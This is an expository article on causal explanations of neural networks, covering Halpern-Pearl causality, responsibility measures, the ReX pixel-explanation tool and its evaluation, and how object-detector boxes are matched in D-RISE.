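# Causal explanations of neural networks beyond image classification: object detectors and language models

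## What is a causal explanation of a neural network?

A causal explanation of a neural network identifies which part of the input, or which component inside the network, a particular output depended on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers, and in fields such as healthcare the manufacturer often keeps them secret. So researchers experiment by changing part of the input or a component, running the network again and comparing the two outputs.

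Philosophers and computer scientists developed much of the theory behind these experiments using examples such as forest fires, elections and broken bottles. Researchers later applied it to image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return one label. The theory suits classifiers well but is harder to apply to object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture, and to language models, which read and write text.

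### Accompanying an output and changing it

Suppose a network labels photographs, and nearly every photograph it labels "cow" shows grass. The network may rely on the grass, or grass may simply be where cows stand, and the network would label a cow on a beach just as readily. Collecting more photographs of the same sort will not distinguish these explanations, but painting over the grass in one photograph and running the network again will show whether the network relied on the grass in that photograph.

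*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places questions about a model on Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung is "Does A correlate with B?", the next is "Does changing A change B?", and the top is "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If h, the pattern of activity at some layer, helps to predict refusal, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), then an observer can decode refusal from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the network may cause both. To find out, an experimenter has to overwrite h with a chosen value and measure p(refusal | do(h := chosen value)), where "do" means that the experimenter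 set the value rather than observed it.

A causal explanation identifies a cause of the network's output. That cause need not be a cause of anything outside the network. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, describes medical networks that learn shortcuts and become unreliable on chest X-rays from a different hospital or machine. Such a shortcut causes the output, and a good explanation should reveal it. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give an example in which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two patches that overlap the racket are each enough to get that label, with a confidence of about 0.23, and so is a patch of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25.

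### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model uses variables and equations to make "changing A changes B" exact. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and a complete setting of them is called a context. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the rest. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses a forest fire as an example. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, M = 1 if an arsonist lights a match, and F = 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation for F is F = max(L, M). The example treats the dryness of the wood and the supply of oxygen as background conditions.

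An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. All other equations stay the same, and we recompute the variables that depend on the altered one. Under do(L := 0), the fire equation simplifies to F = M. The equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a programming language. If we see the forest burning, we have reason to suspect lightning, but if we set it alight ourselves, do(F := 1), we learn nothing about lightning, because no equation runs from F back to L.

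A neural network already has this form, because each layer computes its values from earlier ones. Anyone with access to a network can also rerun it on the same input with one thing altered, which few other subjects of causal research allow. A doctor, for example, cannot treat the same patient both with and without a drug. Because networks can be rerun this way, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls counterfactuals easy to obtain in them. Joshi and colleagues, with Mueller among them, are warier and hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a rerun shows what this network does with this altered input, but not what an altered internal value means or whether the network would respond the same way to the next input.

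Every causal claim is relative to a model, and two reasonable models of the same event can disagree about its causes. For example, oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire in a model that has no variable for oxygen. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a virtue, since it moves the argument to which model represents the situation better. For a neural network, choosing pixels, patches, words or sentences as the variables determines what can be identified as a cause.

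### Necessary and sufficient causes

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Lawyers check for this with the "but-for" test. A sufficient cause brings about the outcome whatever else happens. A cause can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as when two arsonists each drop a match in a forest. If the forest burns only when both matches are dropped, each match is necessary but not sufficient. If one match is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

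For images, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn sufficiency and necessity into tests that a computer can run. The sufficiency test masks every pixel outside a chosen set (replaces it with a fixed value such as black) and checks whether the label stays the same. The necessity test masks only the pixels in the set and checks whether the label changes.

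The pixel test shows a weaker kind of sufficiency than the arsonist example. A single match burns the forest whatever the other arsonist does, and Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, likewise require a sufficient cause to produce the outcome in every context. The pixel test checks only the context in which everything else is masked. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug is enough for the label "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but the complete photograph is labelled "ladybug" again.

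### Why "remove it and see" is not enough

Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "A dull, tedious film" negative. The label stays the same if either "dull" or "tedious" is deleted, but changes if both are. Under the but-for test, a word is a cause only if deleting it alone changes the label, so neither word counts as a cause, even though the two words clearly produced the label.

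Either "dull" or "tedious" is enough to make the review negative, just as either source is enough to start the forest fire (negative = max(dull, tedious)). Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough alone. Any method that removes one part at a time will miss such causes, and Mueller argues that experiments on components inside a network have the same problem.

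Halpern and Pearl fix the test by applying it under a contingency, a hypothetical change to some of the other variables. C is an actual cause of E if both happened, E depends on C under some contingency, and no part of C is superfluous. For "dull", the contingency is deleting "tedious", after which the review is negative with "dull" and not negative without it. So "dull" is an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is "tedious".

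Contingencies need a limit, or too many things count as causes. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw, which correctly makes her throw a cause. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy's throw, which would make his throw a cause too, even though his rock never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for which rock hits, and require that a contingency preserve the actual course of events: with C in place, E must still happen under the contingency, even when variables between C and E are returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock did not actually hit, and if that is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle does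 not shatter. Cases like this, where one cause produces the effect before a backup can, are called preemption.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that a contingency may only hold variables fixed at their actual values. This rules out deleting "tedious", since the word was present. Under the modified definition, "dull" and "tedious" together are the cause of the verdict, and each word is only part of a cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older ones, and Kelly and Chockler adopt the convention that part of a cause is a cause. We can therefore say that each word caused the verdict, but only under the older definition or that convention.

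### Degrees of responsibility

A word that shares its work with one other word seems to matter more than a word that shares it with ten. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on this. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause. Something that is not a cause gets 0. In the film review one deletion is enough to make the other word decisive, so k = 1 and each word has responsibility 1/2. With a third word of the same kind ("A dull, tedious, lifeless film") each would have 1/3.

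A voter's degree of responsibility for an election result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's own vote is decisive. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy has responsibility 1/2 because her throw becomes decisive only if Billy's is removed, and Billy has 0. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility.

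*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) applies the formula to pixels, where k is the number of other pixels one has to paint over before painting over the given pixel changes the label. This contingency-based responsibility can give a pixel a different score than a later measure for image classifiers, which is based on the size of sufficient explanations.

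Responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, it does not behave like a probability. The eleven voters' shares add up to 11/6, and those of the six narrow winners add up to 6. Responsibility also depends on which changes count as possible. In another example from the same work, one voter controls eight votes and a second controls three, all cast for the winner. The second voter has responsibility 1/2, because the three votes become decisive if the first voter splits the eight evenly. If the first voter cannot split them, the second voter can never be decisive and has responsibility 0. The number k counts changes, regardless of how large or natural each one is.

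Counting also takes a lot of computation, because an exact answer can require trying every set of other parts, and a 100-word review has about 10^30 such sets. Practical tools, such as the ReX program for image classifiers, therefore approximate the answer.

### Classifiers, detectors and language models

An image classifier takes a fixed-size grid of pixels and computes a score for each label on a fixed list, which often has a thousand labels. It outputs the label with the highest score. The same image always produces the same label.

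An object detector has to locate objects as well as label them, and the number of objects is not known in advance. The network first produces many candidate boxes, often thousands, each with coordinates, a label and a confidence score. A filter then removes most of them. It first deletes every box whose score is below a threshold, say 0.5. Many of the remaining boxes are near-copies around the same object, and a procedure called non-maximum suppression thins them out. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box with the same label that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box remaining until none is left to check.

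Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a copy shifted 2 pixels to the right share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. With a suppression threshold of 0.5, the detector removes the box with the lower score. If the copy is shifted by 4 pixels instead, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, so both boxes stay and the detector reports two objects.

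Non-maximum suppression creates the same kind of preemption as the Suzy and Billy example, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's would otherwise have shattered. The higher-scoring box removes an overlapping box that would otherwise have appeared in the output. If masking some pixels lowers the first box's score, the second may appear in almost the same place. Some later detectors, including DETR (2020), learn to predict one box per object and skip this step.

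A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The film was", it might assign 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "long" and the remainder to thousands of others. The system then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A different draw early on changes the input to every later step, so the same prompt can lead to quite different answers. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but many applications don't do so. When sampling is on, a difference between the answers before and after an intervention may be due to chance alone.

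### What an image classifier supplies for free

The definitions of cause and responsibility leave many choices to whoever builds the causal model. For an image classifier, four of these choices have nearly ready-made answers.

An image classifier's input positions are fixed. Masking one pixel leaves every other pixel in place and doesn't change the image's size. Deleting a word from a sentence, however, moves every later word one position earlier.

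Images also have a plausible masking value to put in place of the removed part. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, observe that a photograph partly covered by a patch of colour is still a valid image, much like one in which an object blocks part of the subject. It is less clear that a sentence with words missing is still a valid sentence.

An experimenter can change the parts of an image separately. Covering a cat's ear, for example, does not alter the pixels of its eye. Without this independence, setting one variable would change others, and the simplified definitions for pixels would no longer be reliable. Chockler and Halpern suspected in 2024 that some pixels may be causally connected, and noted that no existing method dealt with this. The 2026 paper replies that a classifier works on data, not on the scene the data depict, and that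 editing some pixels in a file never changes others. This seems right about what the experimenter does to the input, but it does not show that a camera could have taken the edited picture. The argument is also only about images, and Chockler, Kelly and Kroening state that independence fails for tabular data and spectra.

The causal model for a classifier needs only one output variable, which is 1 if the masked image keeps its original label and 0 if it does not. This simplifies slightly, since many classifiers can return several labels, but it rarely causes trouble. A detector, however, may return thirty boxes, and after an intervention one may have shifted by a few pixels, another may have a new label and a third may be gone. A language model may return a whole paragraph. For these models, the experimenter has to decide which property of the output counts as the effect before looking for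 its causes.

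## How do causal explanations work for image classifiers?

ReX is a program that explains an image classifier's label by finding a small set of pixels that is enough to produce it. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, published by Chockler and colleagues in June 2026, gives the full theory and algorithm. ReX submits altered copies of an image to the classifier and reads the resulting labels. It needs no access to the network's internal filters, and it explains one label on one image, not an average effect over many images. According to ReX's *Background information* page, the program developed from DeepCover, a 2020 tool that ranked pixels with a statistical method for locating software bugs. The 2021 version replaced that method with causal responsibility.

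### The causal model and the sufficient explanation

The causal model is binary, with one variable for each pixel and one for the output. A pixel's variable is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a masking value replaces it. The output variable, O, is 1 if the network gives the masked image the same label as the original and 0 otherwise. The model has depth 2 because the pixel variables directly determine O, whose equation represents the whole network.

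According to ReX's *Configuration* page, the default masking value is 0, which ReX inserts after normalising the image. This value is usually not black. Many networks' normalisation subtracts the average colour of the training images, so for those networks 0 represents that average colour, a mid-grey.

A sufficient explanation is a set S of pixels that meets two conditions:

1. If every pixel is masked and those in S then get their original values back, O = 1.
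2. No smaller set contained in S has the same effect.

This definition starts from a blank image rather than the photograph. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels S is a sufficient explanation exactly when masking S is an actual cause, under Halpern's modified definition, of the blank image not getting the label. The causal claim is therefore that restoring only these pixels would bring the label back. Only the necessity test shows whether the photograph would lose its label without them.

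The proof assumes that the blank image gets a different label from the photograph. If both get the same label, the empty set meets the two conditions but explains nothing. This could easily happen with a medical classifier that returns "tumour" or "no tumour", since a blank scan shows no tumour. Chockler and Halpern point out a related problem with explaining the answer "no tumour". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters more than another, and a tool that ranks pixels has no basis for its ranking. They suggest explaining such an answer with a net of healthy pixels, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest possible tumour.

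### Sufficient responsibility

ReX ranks pixels by their degree of sufficient responsibility, which is

1/|S|,

where S is the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the pixel and |S| is the number of pixels in it. A pixel that belongs to no sufficient explanation gets 0.

A part's sufficient responsibility is higher when it needs fewer other parts to produce the label. Its contingency-based responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever the ear or the tail is visible. Each is enough alone, so each has sufficient responsibility 1. Each has contingency-based responsibility 1/2, because masking the ear changes the label only if the tail is already masked, and vice versa. If the network needs both parts, each has sufficient responsibility 1/2 and contingency-based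 responsibility 1. The pseudocode in the 2026 paper contains the formula 1/(k + 1), but the paper's formal definition and its example use sufficient responsibility, as do the numbers below.

### How ReX searches for the pixels

An image has too many sets of pixels to test them all, so ReX starts by splitting it at random into four large rectangular parts, numbered 0 to 3. It then runs the classifier on every combination of these parts. There are 15 non-empty combinations, but one is the whole image, which has already been classified, so 14 queries remain.

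Suppose a bison stands in the left half of a photograph, with part 0 at the top left and part 2 at the bottom left, and the classifier labels the image "bison" only when both parts are visible. Of the 14 combinations of one to three parts, three keep the label: {0, 2}, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 2, 3}. The smallest is {0, 2}, so parts 0 and 2 each have sufficient responsibility 1/2. Parts 1 and 3 have responsibility 0, because any combination that keeps the label with one of them also keeps it without that part.

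ReX then splits the responsible parts further, one at a time. It divides part 0 into four smaller parts and tests their combinations in the same way. Meanwhile, it keeps part 2 at its original values, because masking part 2 would remove the label whatever part 0 contained. It then splits part 2 while keeping part 0 at its original values. A part gains no responsibility while ReX is keeping it unchanged.

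ReX stops splitting when a part covers fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. The second case occurs when the decisive object is in the middle of the image and each quarter contains a necessary piece of it. Each part then has a responsibility of 1/4, so ReX can't use these values to choose where to search next, and it starts again from a different split.

A single run gives a crude map because the result depends on where the first cuts fall. ReX runs the search 20 times by default, each time from a new random split, and combines the results. Within a run, it divides a part's responsibility equally among the part's pixels. If the responsibility is 1/2, a part of 10 pixels adds 1/20 to each pixel's score, while a part of 1,000 pixels adds 1/2,000. In the paper's example of a partly hidden bus, the map after one run shows a rough area of interest. With more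 runs, it develops two peaks, on either side of the person who blocks the view, and after 100 runs the peak around the rear tyre clearly dominates.

ReX extracts an explanation from the map by starting with the blank image and restoring pixels in order of their score, by default 10 at a time, until the classifier returns the original label. The resulting set of pixels is certain to be sufficient, because the classifier returned that label with only those pixels restored. The set may not be minimal, since some pixels added early may be unnecessary.

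### Why ReX settles for an approximation

Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. This means that anyone can refute a claim that a set is minimal by showing a smaller set that also works, but no known method can efficiently confirm a true claim in every case, since that may require ruling out every smaller set.

The difficulty arises partly because adding pixels can change a classifier's label. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, the label for a ladybug image briefly changes to "newt" when a few more of the ladybug's pixels are revealed. If adding pixels never removed the original label, one could check that a set is minimal by dropping each pixel in turn. But a set might lose the label when any one pixel is dropped and regain it when fifty are dropped.

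The approximate search is much cheaper. The number of queries is at most proportional to

2^s × n × N,

where s is the number of parts in each split, n the number of pixels and N the number of runs. With s = 4, N = 20 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this comes to about 16 million. That is a worst case, in which ReX would follow every branch down to single pixels. By default it follows only the smallest combination that keeps the label. If the cuts were even and one part were always enough, seven rounds of splitting would bring the parts below 10 pixels, and 20 runs would take about 2,000 queries. In the paper's experiments ReX needed about 6 seconds per image.

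The shortcut relies on high-responsibility pixels lying inside high-responsibility parts. It could fail if the decisive pixels are scattered and each is surrounded by irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept that this is possible, especially in adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a classifier, but report that they did not encounter it in practice.

### How small the explanations are

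The 2026 evaluation compares ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers. Most of these tools produce a saliency map. Grad-CAM computes its map from a late layer of the network using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Integrated Gradients, NoiseTunnel and GradientSHAP also use gradients, and LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the image, and RISE averages over random masks. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing credit among players.

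The images come from three public collections (ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD) and from a set called Photobombing, which the researchers made by pasting patches over ImageNet pictures without changing the label. None of the rivals searches for a minimal sufficient set, so the researchers applied ReX's last step to every tool's map and restored pixels in the order of that map until the label returned. The average share of the image needed on ImageNet was:

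| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX has the smallest explanations in every column. However, the paper's headline figure of 3 to 5% is for ResNet50 and ConvNext. On ViT, a classifier that uses the transformer design found in language models, ReX needed 14 to 22% of the image, depending on the collection. The comparison also somewhat favours ReX because ReX, unlike the other tools, is designed to minimise size as this procedure measures it.

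A second measure is where the explanation lies. On Photobombing with ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation fell outside the pasted patch, compared with 85 to 92% for the other tools. On Pascal VOC, 64% fell inside the outline that people had drawn around the object, twice the share of the next best tool. On ECSSD, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX. The patch is a fair test because it covers up information about the object. The human outline is a more doubtful one, because an explanation that correctly exposed a network's reliance on the background would score badly. Chockler and colleagues hold that a good explanation should reveal what the model uses, even if a person finds it strange.

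The size of an explanation depends heavily on the classifier. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX with the same settings on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average explanation covered about 5% of the image for a large ConvNext, the lowest of the 15, and 25% for an Inception model. All 15 needed more pixels for pictures they classified wrongly than for those they classified correctly. The location of the pixels also varied between models. For one photograph of a seashell, most models used pixels near the top of the shell, while a ResNet152 used a completely different region. The researchers suggest that the very small explanations for the largest models may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned details of its training images that do not generalise.

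A small explanation can also get its label with very little confidence, because O records only whether that label comes first among a thousand. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels a photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, and the sufficient explanation gets the same label with confidence 0.04. ReX's documentation warns that low-confidence explanations can stop producing the label when the classifier processes images one at a time instead of 64 at a time, because of tiny rounding differences.

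Kelly and Chockler therefore define a complete explanation, which must pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests and can also be required to reach a chosen level of confidence. For the washbasin, the complete explanation has confidence 0.76, higher than that of the whole photograph, and masking it leaves a picture that the network labels "toilet seat". To match the original confidence exactly, they had to add pixels that lowered the confidence, and the set grew to 82% of the image. Across their experiments, sets that reproduced both the label and its confidence took up about 53% of the image on average. An explanation covering 4% of the image therefore accounts for the label, but the network's confidence depends on far more of the image.

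### Several explanations for one image

Most images have more than one sufficient explanation. Chockler and colleagues built MultEx, a version of ReX, to find them, and described it in the 2025 conference version of their paper on multiple explanations. MultEx computes ReX's responsibility map, then places a circular "searchlight" at a random spot and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the classifier doesn't return the original label, MultEx widens the circle a few times and then moves it towards an area of higher responsibility. Once the classifier returns the label, MultEx trims the circle's contents to a small sufficient set. After ten searches, it keeps the largest collection of sets that do not overlap, or that overlap by no more than the user allows.

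ResNet50 had at least two non-overlapping explanations for about 92% of 3,923 ImageNet images. Three was the most common number, and more than six was rare. When each explanation also had to reach 90% of the network's confidence on the whole image, about 48% of the images still had two or more. So the redundancy comes partly from accepting weak explanations, but much of it remains when they are excluded.

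In theory, an image can have a very large number of sufficient explanations. Suppose a classifier answers "green" if at least half of an image's n pixels are green, and the image is entirely green. Every set of n/2 pixels is then a sufficient explanation, so a 4-pixel image has 6 explanations and a 20-pixel image has 184,756. Chockler and colleagues prove that this is the maximum for any classifier on an image of the same size.

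An image with several explanations is like the film review that is both "dull" and "tedious". Removing one patch at a time would miss the causes of its label, because the remaining patches can still produce it. Finding only one sufficient explanation can also mislead someone who is checking a network for faults. MultEx discovered that a patch of a tennis player's shorts gets the label "racket" only because it kept searching after it had found the racket.

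### Insertion and deletion curves

A classification can have several explanations, and this matters when researchers score saliency maps. The 2018 RISE paper introduced two widely used scores, insertion and deletion. For insertion, researchers start from a blank image, restore pixels in the map's order of importance, and plot the classifier's confidence in the label. For deletion, they start from the full image and mask pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map is usually taken to have a high insertion score, because the label appears quickly, and a low deletion score, because it disappears quickly.

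Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the classifier's confidence in the whole image, so an insertion score can exceed 1 if part of an image gets the label with more confidence than the whole. On ImageNet with ResNet50, ReX had the highest insertion score, 1.11, followed by Grad-CAM at 1.01. On ViT, however, LIME had a better insertion score than ReX on all four collections.

ReX is far from the best on deletion, where lower scores are better. On ImageNet with ResNet50 it scored 0.34, against 0.10 for GradientSHAP. Chockler and colleagues argue that the deletion score reflects how many sufficient explanations an image contains for the model's label, rather than a fault in ReX's explanation. Their main example is a photograph of a starfish, for which ReX's map has an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but an apparently poor deletion score of 0.32. The map has four peaks, each containing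 a separate sufficient explanation, so the model still gives the same label until the deletion has damaged all four. A photograph of a bison whose map has only one peak has a deletion score of 0.10. They also conclude that a tool can lower its deletion score by producing a noisy map, which scatters the deleted pixels and breaks up every explanation at once.

Their own results give this argument some support. If a map ranked pixels at random, its insertion and deletion scores would be equal on average, because inserting a random half of the pixels produces the same kind of image as deleting a random half. KernelSHAP's scores are nearly equal, at 0.25 for insertion and 0.26 for deletion on ImageNet with ResNet50. Its ranking therefore seems to carry very little information, yet its deletion score is better than ReX's.

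But scatter cannot fully explain GradientSHAP's deletion score of 0.10, which is well below what a random order would achieve on the same images and network. Its map must pick out pixels whose removal is especially damaging to the classification. The deletion score thus seems to measure how quickly one can destroy a label, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. It is a poor test of a tool that looks for sufficient sets, and comparing it across images with different numbers of explanations makes little sense.

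### Do pixels cause one another?

The depth-2 model has no arrows between pixels, and much of the theory depends on this. Chockler and Halpern call a set of variables causally independent if setting some of them does not change the others in any context. When the variables are causally independent, the definition of a cause for the blank image no longer needs contingencies, and the two conditions for a sufficient explanation are enough.

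To show how independence can fail, Chockler and Halpern describe two coupled pixels, modeled on the story of Suzy and Billy. Both pixels have power, but whenever the first lights up, it switches the second off. The classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. Turning the first pixel off lets the second light up, so the output stays "active" and the but-for test finds no cause. To identify the first pixel as the cause, an analysis must include the coupling and hold the second pixel dark.

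The 2026 paper's reply that editing some pixels in a file never changes the others is correct under the formal definition. The coupling in the example comes from the device that made the picture. Once the picture is a file, an experimenter can darken the first pixel and the second stays dark. The pixels of a cat's ear and eye are correlated because a cat produced both, but a common cause doesn't make either a cause of the other. Chockler and colleagues make an exception for models that are said to learn causes and not just correlations, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features of the object and then derive the label from them.

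The reply explains what happens to the input, but the correlations between pixels still affect how to interpret the output. A classifier is trained on photographs in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and masking 96% of an image produces something unlike any of those photographs. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that virtually every image ReX creates is out of distribution. They are reassured that classifiers still label such images sensibly and that the sufficient pixels almost always lie on or overlap the object.

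*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that networks trained on whole pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, could classify them with very high accuracy from a selected 5% of the pixels. People who saw the same pixels were right 19% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for the full pictures. The networks were evidently responding to patterns that mean little to a person. A sufficient explanation can reveal such a pattern, but it does so by showing the network a strange image. Even if the pixels are enough for the classification on a grey background, the network may not have relied on them when it saw the whole photograph.

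### A test in which the right answer is known

No photograph comes with a correct list of the pixels that caused its label, so every score described so far is indirect. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* by explaining networks that compute logical formulae. A formula's inputs are true or false and don't influence one another, and one can calculate exactly how responsible each input is for the result.

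The calculation uses contingency-based responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing the input in question reverses the result. Take the formula "(A or B) and C" with all three inputs true, so that the result is true. Changing C alone makes the result false, so C has responsibility 1. Changing A makes the result false only if B changes too, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2. For formulae in which each variable occurs once, the researchers give an algorithm that finds the responsibilities in two passes. The first works upwards from the inputs and counts the fewest changes that would reverse each part of the formula. The second works downwards and adds up the changes that each input would need elsewhere. Other formulae require checking every combination of inputs.

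They generated ten random formulae for each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained a network on each until it made no errors. Every network had 12 inputs, so at least two were irrelevant. They then compared each tool's scores with the true responsibilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and increases the more they differ. The tools included B-ReX, a version of ReX for this kind of data that replaces an input with the value "unassigned" instead of a colour.

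B-ReX came closest to the true values at every size. For formulae of 10 variables that used only "and" and "or", its divergence was 0.046, against 0.072 for DeepLift, which uses the network's internals, and 0.175 for Shapley values. When the formulae also used "not" and "exclusive or", the divergences were 0.072 for B-ReX, 0.105 for Integrated Gradients and 0.269 for Shapley values. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so making one input true can make the result true or false, depending on the other input. The researchers argue that Shapley values are unreliable here because they treat each input as adding a fixed contribution.

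Gradient tools outperformed B-ReX in one case. For the formula "(A exclusive-or B) and (C exclusive-or D)", the researchers also used an older metric, which measures how often a tool's top-ranked inputs are exactly the relevant ones. A simple gradient map succeeded 77% of the time, DeepLift 73% and B-ReX 64%.

The test favours B-ReX because the correct answer is defined as the quantity B-ReX tries to estimate. Shapley values are designed to divide credit in a different sense, so a large distance from causal responsibility does not make them wrong. The result does show that a search by splitting and masking can recover causal responsibility from a network's outputs alone, which is harder to demonstrate with photographs. It is only indirect evidence about ReX's pixel maps, because these rank pixels by sufficient responsibility. They also cover tens of thousands of pixels, and checking every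 combination of inputs is feasible only for small formulae.

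## When an image is changed, which box counts as the same detection?

For a classifier, ReX compares two labels to check whether masking has changed the output. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the boxes for a masked image may not correspond one to one with those for the original. Suppose a detector finds two dogs sitting close together on a sofa, and we want to know why it found the left one. We mask part of the photograph and run the detector again. The left dog's box may now be narrower, carry the label "cat", or have split into one box around the head and another around the body. It may also have vanished, while a new box has appeared around a cushion. Because the detector doesn't track boxes from one run to the next, we need a matching rule to decide which new box, if any, counts as the original detection.

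The rule for matching boxes affects the explanation. Suppose masking some pixels makes the detector return a narrower box. If that box counts as the same detection, the masked pixels were not necessary for it. Under a stricter rule, the detection is lost, so the same pixels were necessary.

### How D-RISE compares boxes

Most later methods borrow their rule from D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). D-RISE describes each candidate box by a detection vector with three parts. L holds the coordinates of the box's corners. O is an objectness score between 0 and 1, the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any class. P is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The similarity between the target t, which is the detection we want to explain, and a candidate j is

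s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j.

The cosine term is 1 when the two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. Some detectors, including the widely used Faster R-CNN, produce no objectness score, so D-RISE omits the last factor for them.

Suppose that after masking, one candidate overlaps the left dog's original box with an IoU of 0.8, its class probabilities have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original ones, and its objectness is 0.9. Its overall similarity to the original detection is the product, 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684, so a low value for any one factor makes it low. D-RISE computes this overall similarity for every candidate and keeps the highest value as the score of the masked image.

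To get from these scores to a saliency map, D-RISE takes the following steps:

1. It draws a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keeps each cell with probability 0.5.
2. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smooths the edges and crops it at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.
3. It masks the image with the result, runs the detector and records the highest similarity to the target.
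4. After 5,000 masks, it adds up the masks, each weighted by its score. A pixel ends up with a high value if the images that showed it tended to score well.

This took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on one Nvidia V100 processor. The same masked images work for every detection in the photograph.

Because the masks are random, the procedure resembles a randomised trial in which showing a pixel is the treatment. It estimates how much showing a pixel raises the score on average when a random half of the image is hidden. This effect is causal, but it differs from ReX's sufficient responsibility, which depends on the smallest set of pixels that preserves the outcome.

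### When a neighbour takes the target's place

Keeping the highest similarity gives misleading scores when objects of the same class stand close together. Suppose a mask hides the left dog completely and the detector returns no box around it. The right dog's box still overlaps the left dog's old position with an IoU of 0.4, its class probabilities are almost the same as the left dog's (a similarity of 0.99), and its objectness is 0.95. The image therefore scores 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.376, more than half of what it scored when the detector had found the target. The score cannot reach zero while the right dog is in view. With a yes-or-no threshold of 0.3, the left dog would still count as detected even though it is hidden.

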